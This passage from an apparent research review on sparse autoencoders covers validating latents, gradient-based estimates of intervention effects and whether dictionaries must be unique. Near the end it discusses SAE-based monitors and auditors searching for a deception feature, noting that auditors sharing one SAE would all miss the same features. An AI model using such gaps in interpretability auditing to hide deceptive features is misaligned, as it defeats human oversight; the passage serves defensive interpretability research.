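*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) treats a latent associated with a concept as only a candidate. The latent becomes a validated read-out if it passes further tests against matched controls, and a causal feature if interventions on it have a large effect that is specific to the concept and exceeds the controls' effects. The thresholds are fixed before the evaluation. Measuring at a fixed place also matters. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that researchers usually measure the effect of removing a latent at the token where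 it fires most strongly, so the token depends on the dictionary being evaluated. Even latents with nearly identical atoms in two SAEs often fired most strongly at different tokens. A frozen baseline and a trained SAE could therefore appear to differ, or to tie, because their effects were measured at different tokens.

Planted features provide the most direct check on atoms and can also show whether codes and atoms agree. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares a good TopK SAE with a deliberately poor one on 22 planted features. For each feature, the study removed the latent with the matching atom and divided the effect on that feature by the effect on everything else. The median ratio was 169 for the good SAE and zero for the poor one. In 17 of the 22 cases, the poor SAE's latent never fired when its feature appeared alone, yet at least one of those features counted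 as found by cosine similarity. A feature match rate should therefore come with a test of whether the matched latent fires for the feature. However, no planted-feature test can show that a language model's activations resemble the synthetic data.

Games and other well-understood tasks offer a compromise, because the network is real and the relevant variables are known. A network that predicts legal moves in Othello or chess needs information about the board, and researchers know the board at every move. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Chanin discusses, used such networks to score SAEs. But we can't infer from the variables alone which directions the network uses for them, or whether it stores "knight on F3" as one feature or as a combination of a piece and a square. The volatility network shows why such tests also need interventions.

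### Using the rest of the network

An edit's effect depends on the network's later layers, so activations alone cannot determine it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. In a simple case, activations have two coordinates, and the second is zero on every natural prompt. One network outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_1 + 5x_2$. Their outputs match on these prompts, so any score computed from the activations and outputs is the same for both. But adding 1 to the second coordinate leaves the first network's output unchanged and raises the second network's output by 5.

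The missing information is available to anyone who has the network's weights. Let $F$ be the output of interest as a function of the activation $H$, and let $\Delta(H)$ be the change that an intervention makes. Guo and colleagues estimate the average effect as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right],$$

which takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. They tested this on four pairs of models and SAEs, with language models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When they removed single latents, the gradient gave the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the nonzero effects, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. The probe's result is worse than guessing, probably because it looks only at the last token and predicts no change at all for latents that fire earlier.

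In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes the phrase "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first by association with the output hardly affected the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much.

Gradients therefore help to choose latents for an intervention, but they do not identify a dictionary, because the formula works for any direction, including a random atom, which will usually have some effect too. To learn whether training produced better units, we would have to compare the size and specificity of single latents' effects in trained and frozen SAEs, at the same tokens and with edits of the same size. Shi and colleagues conclude from their review that controlling a model on a specific task with a few latents can distinguish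 trained dictionaries from frozen random ones.

### Which claims need unique atoms

Many uses of SAEs depend only on recoverability, and the evidence should fit the claim.

| Claim | What has to be true | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| These latents detect a concept | The concept is recoverable from the codes | Accuracy on new kinds of text, compared with a probe on the activations |
| This edit changes one fact and spares others | Some group of latents has a selective effect | Cause and isolation reported separately, compared with no edit and with frozen baselines |
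| This latent affects the output | Its atom has a causal effect | Removal at a stated token, compared with matched-random latents |
| The network computes with this feature | Later layers use this direction, and not only a subspace that contains it | Specific effects of the single latent, which other atoms for the same subspace do not reproduce |
| These atoms are the network's features | The dictionary is identifiable and describes the network's computation | All of the above, and agreement between independent runs |

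A monitor belongs in the first row. A company that wants an alarm for requests about weapons can train a classifier on the codes. It doesn't matter if the atoms are turned by 45 degrees, as long as the classifier works on future requests. Editing requires more, because the decoded activation has to affect the network in the intended way. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this distinction for its own method, which guarantees that new readouts fitted to the reconstruction will work well, but not that the network's existing layers can use the reconstruction.

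The claim that a network computes with a feature goes beyond both. One could test it by replacing a group of atoms that together support an edit with other atoms that span the same subspace, then repeating the interventions one latent at a time. If the replacements had equally specific effects, the result would support the claim for the subspace but give no reason to prefer the original atoms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the related point that a latent can have one clear meaning and help reconstruction without being a causally meaningful unit.

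### Useful without being unique

SAEs can be useful tools whether or not they recover true features. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. To train an ordinary probe, a researcher must first name a concept and collect examples, whereas an SAE produces thousands of candidate directions without either step. The researcher can then take an interesting latent, such as one that suggests an unexpected bias in the model, and test it on new text or by intervention. A successful result remains valid even if another SAE would not contain the same latent.

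For some concepts, it is unclear what a unique set of atoms would be. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a dictionary can represent a continuous concept either with a few directions that span it or with many atoms that each cover a small part. For example, the day of the year could lie on a circle. Two perpendicular atoms with positive and negative coefficients can describe every date, and so can twelve atoms that each respond to about a month. The set of twelve is easier to label and the set of two is more compact, so a user can reasonably choose either. People who only need a common vocabulary can all use the same published SAE, so it does not matter that a second training run would have given a different one.

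Nelson and colleagues reply that SAEs have high-stakes uses, including steering and oversight, for which identifiability seems a "bare minimum" requirement. Their argument is strongest when someone uses an SAE to search for problems that nobody has named yet. An auditor can test only the latents that the SAE contains. If the auditor finds none for deception, the network may have no such feature, or the training run may have divided it among other latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, about a quarter of one run's atoms had no close match in a second run. If everyone used the same published SAE, all auditors would miss the same features.

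The frozen baselines also raise doubts about the practical case for SAEs. If an SAE is only a tool, it should be judged against tools for the same job that are simpler or use less compute. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes usually detect labelled concepts at least as well as SAEs do. SAEs should have the advantage in finding unlabelled concepts, but the Soft-Frozen Decoder's latents were nearly as easy to describe as a trained SAE's. A more informative comparison would give auditors either a trained SAE or a frozen one and count how many planted problems they find in a model.

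Another option is to change the network to suit the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work in which Chen and colleagues fine-tune a language model around a fixed SAE. The model's activations then have to be sparse combinations of the SAE's atoms, while the model keeps most of its ability on tasks. If the atoms overlap little, each activation has only one sparse code. This holds only for the fine-tuned model, so an auditor could rely on the codes only if that model were the one in use.
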